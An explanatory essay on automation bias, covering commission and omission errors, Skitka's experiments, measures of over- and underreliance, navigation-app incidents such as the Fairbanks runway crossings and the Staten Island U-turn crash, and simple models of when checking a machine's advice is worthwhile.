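# Automation bias: when people follow a machine's wrong advice and when they catch it

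## What automation bias is and how it is measured

In the 2010s, a bug in the Uber app sent San Francisco drivers to a cargo site at the airport. A driver who knew where the passenger terminal was but followed the app's route to the cargo site anyway showed what psychologists call automation bias.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on its silence, instead of checking other available information. The machine can be anything from a warning light to a chatbot, though much of the research concerns decision aids, which recommend an action and leave the choice to a person. The other information might be an instrument, a road sign, a colleague's opinion, or local knowledge that the machine lacks. Contrary information has to be available, because a driver who has only the app to go on neglects nothing by following it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET,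 a research center at Georgetown University, likewise says that the danger with AI systems arises when people favor a system's suggestion "even in the face of contradictory information."

### Where the term comes from

The concern predates the term "automation bias." In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens when designers treat the human operator as the unreliable part of a system and try to remove that person. She noted that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and said designers often give little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

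One of those leftover tasks is watching the automation and taking over when it fails. To notice that a machine is doing its job badly, a person has to know what doing it well looks like. That knowledge comes from practice, which operators get less of once the machine does the job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent restatement of the argument, adds that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be no use if they had to take over. Someone who has driven in a city for years by following an app, and never learned its streets, is in roughly this position when the app goes wrong.

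Automation bias occurs when an operator could tell that a machine has failed but does not, or does tell and goes along with it anyway. This differs from the case Bainbridge described, in which the operator may be unable to tell. The term came out of aviation research in the mid-1990s. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Linda Skitka described a four-year effort with her fellow psychologist Kathleen Mosier to understand what they had been calling "automation bias." The aviation industry and its regulators had automated more of the flying in response to accidents they blamed on human error. Skitka accepted that the aids were generally accurate and that planes flew safely with them, but she was concerned that indiscriminate reliance on them would partly replace old human errors with new ones.

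The term has since entered European law. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of that duty to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

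### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

Skitka and Mosier's work distinguished two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice when evidence against it is available. For example, an app directs a driver to turn right for the passenger terminal, and the driver does so even though a large sign over the road points left. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the road ahead is closed, but an app that usually warns of closures gives no warning, and the driver goes past an orange closure sign without registering it.

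Commission errors can happen in at least two ways. The driver may never look at the sign because the app has already supplied an answer, or may read the sign, see that it conflicts with the app, and decide that the app is more likely to be right. Skitka called the failure to look further a "short-circuited analysis" and contrasted it with discounting, where people notice the other information but give it too little weight. The two probably need different remedies, since a bigger sign might help a driver who did not look but would do much less for one who read it and still trusted the app.

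Researchers often conflate automation bias with complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. A driver whose car steers itself along a highway is complacent if he looks up from his phone once a minute when the car's record and speed call for a look every few seconds, even if the car steers perfectly. Complacency can exist without any error because it describes how someone monitors a system, whereas automation bias describes how someone responds when the system gives a particular output or fails to give one. Automation bias can also occur without complacency, as with the driver who reads every sign and still believes the app.

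Complacency and automation bias overlap, since poor monitoring can lead to an omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, notes that researchers had usually treated them separately and presents a single model of attention intended to explain both. According to the review, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency is hard to establish because a researcher has to say how often a sensible person would have checked the machine. A missed failure isn't enough evidence, since a sensible person might check a reliable machine only occasionally and would sometimes miss a failure as a result.

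### Why a followed error is not yet a bias

A person who follows a wrong recommendation has made a mistake, or at least reached a wrong result. This counts as evidence of automation bias only if two other conditions are met.

Following a wrong recommendation counts as automation bias only if the person had contrary information. A driver who has taken passengers to the San Francisco airport a hundred times can be faulted for following a wrong route there, but a driver who arrived in the city last week and has never been to the airport can't, because the wrong route looks like any other. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because checking a recommendation before acting on it takes some time, effort or risk. Reading a sign through the windshield takes a glance, while pulling over to phone the airport takes several minutes and may annoy the passenger. If "available" information includes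 anything a person could in principle have found out, nearly every case of following wrong advice counts as bias, even when following the machine was reasonable.

Measuring automation bias also requires a comparison with people who faced the same cases without the machine, and those people must have done better. Suppose 100 drivers use an app with a faulty airport route, and 30 of them end up at the cargo site instead of the terminal. If 30 of another 100 drivers without the app also end up there because the airport's roads are confusing, the app has added nothing to the error rate. If only five of them do, the app accounts for 25 of the 30 errors. Case reports of drivers who follow bad directions almost never include such a comparison.

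Skitka studied automation bias by giving 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into its red zone, or their symbol passed a marker on the map, they had to press the right button. Forty of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The others had only the instruments. Each student went through 100 events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each.

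The aid failed on twelve events, giving no prompt on six and a direction that the instruments contradicted on the other six. Skitka had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. The instrument readings were on the screen and easy to check, and the students knew to trust them over the aid.

Of the six events that the aid did not announce, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (about 41 percent), while the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 (about 3 percent). This is good evidence that the aid itself caused most of the omissions. Skitka drew this conclusion in *Automation* because both groups had identical events and tasks, so a general tendency toward complacency would have shown up in both.

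The same experiment provides weaker evidence on commission errors. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. These numbers are high, given that the gauges and the map showed each direction to be wrong. But Skitka had no unaided rate for comparison because, in her view, a commission error is logically possible only where there is an aid to follow. That is true of the error as she defined it, but a researcher could still count how often people without an aid take the same wrong action on the same event. Without that count, it is hard to say how much of the 3.92 is due to the aid. Some students might have pressed a wrong button anyway in a busy task, though probably not on four events out of six.

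Excessive faith in the aid does not seem to explain these results. Asked afterward, the aided students guessed that it had announced about 81 percent of events; the true figure was 94 percent. They underestimated the accuracy of its directions by a similar margin, yet they still relied on it. (They gave these estimates after seeing it fail, so they may have thought better of it at the start.) Because trust and reliance can differ in this way, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. People may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do when the machine is wrong.

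The aided students also did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. So the aid produced both a clear bias and a net benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how often the aid fails, which the experimenter chooses.

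### The four outcomes

Machine advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong advice that a person follows. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, measured as the share of right advice that a person rejects. A study that looks only at the machine's errors will miss underreliance. Overreliance and underreliance are also called misuse and disuse, older terms that Ibrahim and colleagues trace to the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley.

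Algorithm aversion is one possible cause of underreliance. It means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, often after seeing the algorithm err. Underreliance can also have other causes, such as overconfidence in one's own judgment. A driver who ignores every route suggestion, whether from an app or a passenger, may underrely on the app without being averse to algorithms in particular.

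Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. An app gives directions for 100 trips and is wrong on 10 of them. Driver A always follows it. Driver B is more suspicious and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong routes, but also 18 of the 90 right ones. Assume that rejecting a wrong route always leads the driver to a right one, and that rejecting a right route always leads to a wrong one.

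| The app's route and what the driver does | Result | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right route, followed | Right | 90 | 72 |
| Right route, rejected | Wrong | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong route, followed | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong route, rejected | Right | 0 | 7 |
| **Trips that go right** | | **90** | **79** |

Driver A's overreliance is 100 percent, the worst possible score, and Driver B's is only 30 percent. Driver B's underreliance is 20 percent, but that rate applies to the 90 trips on which the machine was right, while overreliance applies to the 10 on which it was wrong. Driver B gets 7 trips right by rejecting wrong advice and 18 trips wrong by rejecting correct advice, so a driver can catch more of the machine's errors and still do worse overall.

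The general rule is simple enough to write down. Let *w* be the share of the app's routes that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong routes that a driver rejects, and *f* the share of right routes that the driver rejects. The share of trips that go right is then

(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wc*

For Driver B this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.79. A driver who always follows the app gets 1 − *w*. Rejecting some routes beats following all of them only if *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*f*, meaning that the driver rejects more wrong routes than right ones. If the app is wrong on 10 trips in 100, a driver who catches 7 errors can reject at most 6 right routes and still do better than one who always follows it. Driver B's habits lower accuracy with this app, but they would raise it if the app were wrong on 30 trips in 100, yielding 77 right trips compared with Driver A's 70.

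The table's assumptions put Driver B at a disadvantage. Several roads usually lead to an airport, and if 11 of the 18 needless rejections had ended well anyway, the two drivers would have tied. The count also treats all wrong trips as equally bad. If following a wrong route did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Driver B would do less harm overall, despite getting fewer trips right. It is easy to imagine differences in harm of that size in medicine or aviation.

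The table also does not show that Driver A is biased. To establish that, we would need to know whether Driver A saw or remembered anything that contradicted the ten wrong routes, and how a driver without the app would have done on those trips. Suppose Driver C has no app and gets 8 of those ten trips right, along with 72 of the other 90. Driver A then does far worse than Driver C on the trips where the app is wrong (0 right against 8), but better over all 100 trips (90 against 80). Skitka's experiment had the same pattern in a less extreme form.

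Ibrahim and colleagues point out that simple acceptance rates cannot show whether people who followed the advice relied on it. A driver who takes the highway a navigation app recommends may have been going that way anyway. One remedy is to record people's own answers before showing them the advice. The share who then change their answer to match the advice is called the switch fraction. If a driver picks the right exit, then switches to the app's wrong one, that is fairly direct evidence that the app swayed them. This method is less realistic, though, because people at work often see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. Having to commit to an answer first may also make people harder to sway.

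For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A driver who expects a trip to take 40 minutes, sees the app's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 minutes out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75. The weight doesn't measure whether the driver was right to move, which depends on how long the trip takes. If it takes 58 minutes, the driver was right, because 55 is closer than 40.

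Other studies compare the accuracy of people working with a machine to that of people working alone, without looking at the individual rates. An employer or a hospital often wants to know this most, but the comparison can completely hide automation bias. Driver A does better than Driver C on this measure, with 90 right trips to 80, despite following every one of the app's mistakes.

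## The Uber airport bug and other reported navigation errors

Some people cite the story of the Uber bug and the airport cargo site to show that drivers defer to software, while others cite it to show that drivers question it.

No news report from the time has come to light, and there is no source for the year, the number of drivers who got the wrong directions or the share who followed them. Drivers could have both followed and ignored the app, if some went to the cargo site while others did not, or if the same drivers followed it once and ignored it afterward, but the story alone is not enough to tell. It illustrates what automation bias would look like, but it is not evidence of how common the bias is.

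The story could still be true without a record, since newspapers seldom report a bug that delays a driver by ten minutes. A different mistake at the same airport is on record only because a traveler complained on Apple's support forum. Posting as Billspoon (2015), in *Embarrassing Maps misdirection at SFO airport*, the traveler described asking Apple Maps for directions to a rental car company and ending up at the passenger terminal, which has no rental cars. The traveler wrote that they knew where the rental car building was but followed the directions anyway, at five in the morning, and lost five or ten minutes.

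### Drivers who followed wrong directions

Other navigation errors are better documented, usually because something went badly wrong. In September 2013, Apple Maps directed people going to the airport in Fairbanks, Alaska, to a taxiway across the main runway from the terminal. Twice that month, a driver followed the directions to the taxiway and then drove across the runway. The drivers passed a gate, warning lights, numerous signs, and painted markings telling them not to proceed, according to *Apple app directs drivers to Alaska airport runway*, an Associated Press story in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The control tower and airport staff noticed the cars and escorted them away. Nobody was hurt, mainly because both drivers crossed early in the morning, between flights.

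Both drivers said they were following their iPhones. Of the reported cases, this one comes closest to a textbook commission error, because plenty of evidence against the route was visible at a glance. But the app's directions ended at the taxiway, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *iPhone map app directs Fairbanks drivers onto airport taxiway* (2013). From there the drivers could see the terminal on the other side of the runway and headed for it. The app had led them somewhere they should not have been, but they decided on their own to cross the runway, which was the most dangerous part of the trip.

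Neither driver knew Fairbanks well. *Apple maps route to AK airport runway reactivated* (Thiessen, 2013) reported that one was a visitor from another state returning a rental car before a flight, and the other was an Alaskan from outside the city. They could see the signs, but they probably had no memory of the right road to check the app against. A sign telling a driver to stop does not show another way to the terminal, which may matter a good deal to someone with a plane to catch.

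Les Gara, a state legislator from Anchorage, was in much the same position that July but refused to follow his phone's directions. He was in an unfamiliar part of Fairbanks, trying to make a flight, when the phone directed him onto a runway for small planes. He later explained that he was "not a big fan of driving on runways." He could catch the error without knowing the area because he knew that cars do not belong on runways.

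The story of Gara's refusal appeared in a newspaper gossip column in August, and the state transportation department contacted his office, but it could not establish exactly which app was at fault. The first crossing was on September 6. The airport complained to Apple through the state attorney general's office, but there was another crossing on September 20. An airport official thought the app was using the center of the airport's property as the destination, because typing in the street address gave the right route. Apple told the airport that it had disabled the faulty directions, but by September 27 they were back, along with a second route to the taxiway. By then the airport had posted a phone number for directions and barricaded the entrance, which would stop even drivers who trusted their phones more than the signs.

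In Denver, drivers had much weaker evidence that the app was wrong. On a Sunday in June 2019, a crash held up traffic on a road to the city's airport, and Google Maps offered a detour. The app estimated that it would cut one driver's trip from 43 minutes to 23, according to Fox News. The detour led onto a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap* reported that some cars could not get through and about 100 others got stuck behind them.

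Drivers on the detour could see that the road was dirt and that other cars were on it. In WUNC's *Google Maps Leads About 100 Drivers Into A 'Muddy Mess' In Colorado* (2019), Monsees recalled following a line of them. Other drivers' choices are normally useful evidence about a road, but if the cars ahead were there because of the same app, they gave her almost no independent evidence that its directions were right.

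The Denver detour is a doubtful example of automation bias for other reasons too. The dirt road is normally packed hard, according to people quoted in The Drive's *100 Cars Stuck on Muddy Colorado Road* (2019), so an unpaved surface was not in itself a sign of error. Drivers near the back may not have seen the mud until the cars in front had stopped. How bad the advice was also depended on the car. Monsees had all-wheel drive and got through with some damage, but many of the others got stuck.

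### When the app's part is in dispute

On March 26, 2018, an Uber driver trying to leave a supermarket parking lot in San Francisco drove onto a pedestrian staircase and got stuck. Barkho reports in *Uber Forgets Cars Can't Take the Stairs, Gets Stuck in Pedestrian Stairwell* that the driver told a reporter Uber's own map had directed him to turn there, though he also partly blamed the design of the parking lot's exit. If the app did send him there, he made a commission error, because he followed its directions despite the staircase, which was very clear evidence that they were wrong.

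Uber disagreed. A company spokesman said Uber had confirmed that "the GPS did not direct the driver down the stairs," according to an update to Hoodline's *Uber Driver Gets Stuck At Church & Market Safeway* (2018) posted the day after the accident. If so, the app gave no wrong advice. It may have given a correct instruction to turn, which the driver applied to the wrong opening. Each side had an obvious reason to prefer its own version, and Hoodline's report does not include the route on the driver's screen.

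The accounts also conflict on simpler matters. Hoodline first reported that the car had no passengers, while Uber said it had two and was on its way to pick up a third. Fox News put the accident on a Sunday, although Hoodline's reporter was at the scene on the Monday. These conflicts matter little for a single accident, but they are a reason for caution about larger collections of cases, which often depend on a driver's word that the app was to blame.

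For about a week in July 2019, another fault in Uber's driver app sent some drivers to the rider's destination instead of the pickup point. This is the closest documented case to the airport bug, although the reports do not mention a cargo site. Riders in Seattle, Fort Lauderdale and Tucson posted complaints as their cars went to the wrong place, and Fox Business' *Uber glitch sends drivers to destinations before picking up passengers* collected several of them. That Friday, Uber told Fox Business that it had fixed the problem.

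The drivers had little chance of catching this error on their own. According to Business Insider's *An Uber glitch appears to have sent drivers to riders' final destinations*, Uber normally hides a rider's destination until the trip begins, so the wrong address would have looked like any other pickup. The riders could catch the error because their screens showed the right location, and one fixed it by phoning the driver and resetting the pickup point. A driver could have phoned every rider before setting off, but few people would call skipping that step bias when the app is nearly always right about where people are.

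Drivers had more reason to doubt the app when the errors recurred. A driver in Fort Lauderdale reported three wrong pickups in two days, and by the third a quick call to the rider would have been sensible. One rider complained that a driver had gone to the destination and refused to cancel the trip when the rider phoned. That driver had contrary information from the rider, who was best placed to know the pickup point. The complaint doesn't include his reason for refusing, which may not have been trust in the app.

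### Motives other than trust

A crash on Staten Island, in New York City, is unusual because the driver has testified about why he followed the app. Streetsblog's *Under Pressure* (October 2025) reports that the Uber driver was on his way to a pickup near the ferry terminal when he heard the app tell him to make a U-turn. Photographs show that a "No U-turn" sign had been there since at least 2015. He made the turn and hit a man on an electric scooter, who fractured several vertebrae and sued both the driver and Uber.

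The driver testified, "I did it because my Uber said to." He gave two reasons for following the app. He said he trusted it to give the correct location. He also said he always followed Uber's directions partly because he was "concerned about the complaints from the passengers" if he strayed from the route.

That worry had some basis. A waiting passenger can watch the car approach on a map, and a driver who leaves the expected path may face a complaint or a cancellation. According to Streetsblog, these can lead to penalties and even to deactivation, which stops the driver from working through the app. Another Uber driver, who had spent 35 years driving limousines, said that customers can always ask why he is making a detour when he is driving the right way, and that all Uber drivers use the in-app directions for fear of conflict. He was speaking at a rally for a bill to limit deactivations,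 and "all" is surely too strong, but the pressure he described is easy to believe.

Uber says the route is a suggestion. Its witness testified that drivers "are expected to follow any and all posted signs," and the company said it does not force them to use its navigation. They can choose Google's or Waze's instead. This is compatible with the drivers' account, because leaving an optional route can still have bad consequences for the driver. Drivers may also doubt that anyone will listen if they explain why they left it. In KQED's *The Faceless Boss*, an earlier report on working for Uber, drivers described strict rules and punishments and said they could not reach a human in charge, even after losing access to the app. Uber officials acknowledged at the time that the company needed to communicate better with drivers.

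The testimony doesn't establish whether the driver missed the sign, read it but trusted the app more, or believed it and turned anyway to avoid trouble with the passenger. All three count as commission errors, but the driver misjudged the app only in the first two cases. In the third, he knew the app was wrong but decided that following it was safer for his livelihood. Warning him about automation bias would not help, but protecting him from unfair complaints might.

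The testimony in the lawsuit also deserves some suspicion, because the driver, as a defendant, had an interest in saying that Uber left him no choice, while Uber had an interest in saying that the choice was his. The injured man's lawyer wanted to know whether Uber's software took account of the sign. When Streetsblog published its report, the two sides were still negotiating the terms on which Uber would disclose how the app produced the instruction.

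Pay can push drivers in the same direction without any threat of punishment. Drivers who stop to check a route lose time they could spend on the next fare, even when the app turns out to be right. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the app is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be.

Some odd instructions turn out to be right. People use navigation apps partly to find routes they would not have thought of, so strangeness alone is poor evidence of a mistake. An unexpected turn may mean that the map is wrong or that there is a crash ahead. Even an absurd direction can have a real advantage. Gara conceded that the runway "in fact was the shortest way" to the main airport, though that did not make it a good route for a car.

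The same doubt applies to the Uber story. People work at airport cargo sites, and some of them presumably order rides, so a driver sent to one for a pickup would have had only a slight reason to suspect a mistake. A driver whose passenger had asked for the terminal would have had a much stronger reason, and could have checked with the passenger. It is unclear from the story whether the drivers were on their way to a pickup or already had passengers.

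### Counting the news reports

A single case may reflect one person's unusual circumstances, so a larger collection should be more informative. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected cases from news reports after police departments and US safety agencies confirmed that no official data existed. They borrowed the method from public health, where researchers have used newspapers to study rare events such as murder-suicides.

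Lin and colleagues searched a news database for English-language stories from 2010 onward about serious incidents involving satellite navigation or map apps. They found 408 relevant articles. Many were opinion columns, and some covered the same event, so two researchers read them all and kept one detailed report for each incident, which left 158 reports. Two coders with training in geography and computer science then classified each incident by its severity, its type and the technology's role, leaving a category blank when the article lacked enough detail.

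The 158 incidents involved 52 deaths. By the study's main count, 44 incidents were fatal, 23 caused serious injuries, 52 led to property damage, legal trouble or similar problems, and 39 mainly caused great inconvenience. Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In another 31, people got stranded or stuck, sometimes for days in remote country, and 25 were long detours. One group of skiers bound for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived at Plagne, a town 715 kilometers away.

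Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, so the 52 deaths can't be treated as a count of deaths from automation bias. One driver killed a cyclist while using a device's zoom function, and another hit a pedestrian while adjusting her GPS in an area she did not know. Looking at a screen while driving is dangerous whether its directions are right or wrong. Some distracted drivers may also have been following bad advice, but the total doesn't show how many.

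The study's coders could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map had missing or incorrect information about a road, most often its width or surface, or the clearance under a bridge. The driver could often have seen the problem through the windshield. Errors about traffic rules, the kind at issue in the Staten Island crash, accounted for only five incidents.

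Another 18 incidents involved instructions or maps that were hard to apply to the road ahead. In one, a man driving at night got an instruction from a navigation device to turn right where a railroad track ran directly beside a freeway on-ramp. He turned onto the track and, ten kilometers later, jumped out before a train destroyed his car. The instruction apparently referred to the on-ramp, so he misapplied an ambiguous instruction rather than following wrong advice. The staircase accident may belong in the same group if Uber's version of it is correct.

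Lin and colleagues also found that 78 percent of the incidents involved people from outside the area. That percentage is based on about 100 cases, because the coders could not tell whether the driver was local in 37 percent of the incidents. The finding fits the idea that local knowledge helps drivers catch errors. One driver who ended up in a swamp said she had assumed the road was fine because she didn't know the area. But the study points out that people also use navigation more when they are away from home. If visitors do most of the driving by GPS, they will have most of the accidents with it, even if locals are no better at spotting a wrong turn.

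In the study's one comparison with ordinary driving, single-vehicle crashes made up 57 percent of its collection, against 15 percent of a representative sample of police-reported US crashes. Drivers in the collection hit buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges especially often, which is roughly what one would expect if devices were sending vehicles down roads too small for them. But the comparison is between types of crash, so it doesn't show whether people crash more often with a navigation device than without one.

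### What cases cannot show

Most drivers who catch a navigation error and take another road tell no one except perhaps a passenger, so these cases rarely reach the press. Gara's refusal did, but he was a state legislator, and his story first ran as gossip. Errors that drivers follow can also go uncounted when the harm is small. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, reports that cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street in the Swiss town of Herisau keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road that is off limits to vehicles.

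An invented example shows how much selective news coverage can mislead. Suppose navigation apps give 10,000 dangerously wrong directions, and drivers follow 500 of them, or 5 percent. One in 50 of the followed errors makes the news, which gives 10 stories. Of the 9,500 errors that drivers catch, one in 5,000 makes the news, which gives about two. Someone who read all 12 stories would think that drivers usually obey bad directions, though they rejected 95 percent of them. Estimating the true rate from news stories would require both reporting rates, which nobody has measured.

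The news stories also leave out how many drivers received the wrong directions. Two drivers are known to have crossed the runway at Fairbanks. That is half of those who received the directions if there were four, but one in 200 if there were 400, in which case the signs stopped nearly everyone. The stories would have been much the same either way. In Denver, reporters counted the cars in the mud, but not the drivers who saw the detour on their phones and stayed in traffic, or who turned around as soon as they saw dirt.

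Lin and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They did not know what share of all such incidents their collection contained, and they warned that the news probably overrepresents fatal ones. They also noted that some fatal incidents may be missed, because when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody left to report that a device had given the directions. Their articles came overwhelmingly (97 percent) from five English-speaking countries. They added that navigation devices have probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help. News searches would mostly miss those trips too.

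Cases are better for establishing what is possible. The Fairbanks crossings are good evidence that a person can drive past a gate, warning lights and several signs because of a phone's directions. They also show how long a known error can persist after someone reports it, which an experiment might miss.

### What a record of the Uber bug would need

Turning the Uber story into a rate of automation bias would take the following information:

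- every trip on which the app displayed the wrong route, including those where nothing went wrong
- where each car went, and where it left the route if it did
- whether the driver was picking someone up or dropping someone off, and what the passenger said
- how often each driver had been to the passenger terminal before
- how often drivers ended up at the cargo site when the app was working, or when they used no app
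- the drivers' own reasons, preferably collected soon afterward

The first two items would be enough to measure overreliance, and the others would help estimate how much of it was bias. Suppose, for illustration, that the app displayed the wrong route on 200 trips to the terminal and 60 of them ended at the cargo site. Overreliance would be 30 percent. Suppose also that drivers new to the airport made 80 of the trips and followed the app on 50, while drivers who knew the terminal made the other 120 and followed it on 10. The rate among drivers with the local knowledge to catch the error would then be about 8 percent. Even that figure would include any driver who recognized the mistake but followed the app to avoid a complaint.

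Uber may once have had much of this information. In the staircase case, Uber took about a day to announce what directions its navigation had given the driver, which suggests that by 2018 it could look them up for a particular trip. Someone would still have had to ask drivers why they stayed on the route, because the records would not show that.

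## When following a machine is reasonable

Whether a driver affected by the Uber bug should have known better depends on how likely the app was to be wrong, what the driver could see and how much trouble it would have been to check. Even complete records of the bug would not settle the question. A simple model of one driver's choice combines these three factors. Every number in it is invented, so the important result is how the answer changes when the numbers change.

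A driver is taking a passenger to the airport terminal, and the navigation app is wrong on 1 percent of such trips. A sign reading "Cargo" appears on 90 percent of wrong routes. It also appears on 1 percent of right ones, because the road to the terminal occasionally passes the cargo area. Assume for now that the driver always notices the sign.

### What the sign tells the driver

Out of 10,000 trips, the app is wrong on 100, and the driver sees the sign on 90 of those. The app is right on the other 9,900, and the driver sees the sign on 99 of those. So the driver sees the sign on 189 trips, and the app is wrong on 90 of them, or about 48 percent.

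This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *p* is the share of trips on which the app is wrong, the chance of an error once the driver has seen the sign is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

The sign is 90 times as common on wrong routes as on right ones, so it is strong evidence that the route is wrong. But the app's routes are right 99 times as often as they are wrong, so even when the sign appears, the app is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

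If the app is wrong on only 0.1 percent of trips, the chance that it is wrong when the driver sees the same sign is about 8 percent. If a known bug makes the app wrong on half of all trips, the chance is about 99 percent. So an observer who knows only that a driver passed a "Cargo" sign can't say how suspicious the driver should have been.

### When it pays to ask

The driver can also ask the passenger. Suppose asking takes 1 minute and reliably reveals a mistake that would otherwise add 20 minutes to the trip. Not asking adds, on average, 20 minutes multiplied by the chance that the app is wrong. That equals 1 minute when the chance is 5 percent, so asking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is higher.

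Before the sign, the app has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the expected loss from driving on is 12 seconds, so it is reasonable to follow the app rather than have a one-minute conversation. At the sign, the expected loss rises to nine and a half minutes, so ignoring the sign is a mistake.

The sensible response to the sign is to ask someone rather than reject the route. If the driver had nobody to ask, and leaving a right route would add the same 20 minutes as following a wrong one, the driver should stay with the app, because the 48 percent chance that the route is wrong is slightly less than half.

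The table compares three habits by the total minutes lost over 10,000 trips.

| Share of trips on which the app is wrong | Chance of an error at the sign | Never asks | Asks only at the sign | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 200 | 129 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 48% | 2,000 | 389 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 99% | 100,000 | 14,550 | 10,000 |

In the first two rows, the driver does best by asking only when the sign appears. With the known bug, the driver should ask every time, because even a route without a sign has a 9 percent chance of being wrong. In the middle row, a driver who asks only when the sign appears still follows the 10 of 100 wrong routes that show no sign. A researcher would record this as 10 percent overreliance, although none of it comes from bias.

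### Checks that can miss the error

Checking a report or a set of figures is more like a search than like asking a question that always works. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, models it that way. Each extra minute of checking has some chance of turning up an error, with diminishing returns. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *c* the loss in minutes from an error that slips through, and *R* the number of minutes it takes to repair one that the checker finds. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above κ/(*c* − *R*).

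In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later if nobody finds it, so the threshold is about 0.85 percent. If the driver needed a minute on average to discover the app's mistake and saved 20 minutes by discovering it, the threshold would again be 5 percent.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(p / threshold), where p is the chance of an error. At the sign, this is about two and a quarter minutes. The driver should then stop checking, even though there is still a 5 percent chance that the route is wrong and the check has missed it, because another minute of checking would take more time than it would save on average.

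In this model, a sensible person checks a machine less as it improves, and the share of jobs with an undetected error stays the same until the machine is good enough that the person need not check it at all. Someone who lets through as many errors as before with a better machine may therefore look complacent without being so. The exact result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent checking. Under other assumptions that Lijo tried, the share changes gradually as the machine improves.

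Misjudging the machine's error rate changes the result a good deal. In the same example, a worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Both figures assume the true error rate is well above the threshold. So a person who is unsure of the error rate has reason to check somewhat more than their best guess suggests.

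A good record can justify not checking, but it takes a while to build. By the usual statistical rule, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. For the driver's 5 percent threshold, 59 correct trips in a row would be enough, provided the next trip is like the others.

### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray thought that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. He argued, with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and alone in 2003, that researchers can't show that someone was complacent without a standard for how often that person should have checked the machine.

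The driver example supports him. When the app is wrong on 1 percent of trips, watching for the sign and then asking saves 1,611 minutes over 10,000 trips, or about ten seconds a trip. When the app is wrong on 0.1 percent, it saves less than half a second a trip. If a driver would give up five seconds a trip to avoid the effort of watching, ignoring the signs is complacent with the first app and sensible with the second. The driver's behavior would be identical with either app, and would sometimes mean driving past a "Cargo" sign on the way to the wrong place.

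Moray and Inagaki also held that so-called complacent behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design," as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The article reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" to be a factor in 75 percent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined, going back to 2005. Aerossurance suggests that this may have been partly a convenient label.

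One of the rail cases, a near miss at Doncaster in 2015, involved no automation but shows that a standard would have to include both the strength of the evidence and the stakes. The workers had walked back safely from a job while trains were running, and assumed that they could do the same after lunch. One safe walk is very weak evidence, because if the chance of a near miss were 1 in 1,000, the walk would still go well 999 times in 1,000. With a life at stake, even a small risk can justify stopping the trains, so the charge of complacency may be easier to support here than in the driver's case.

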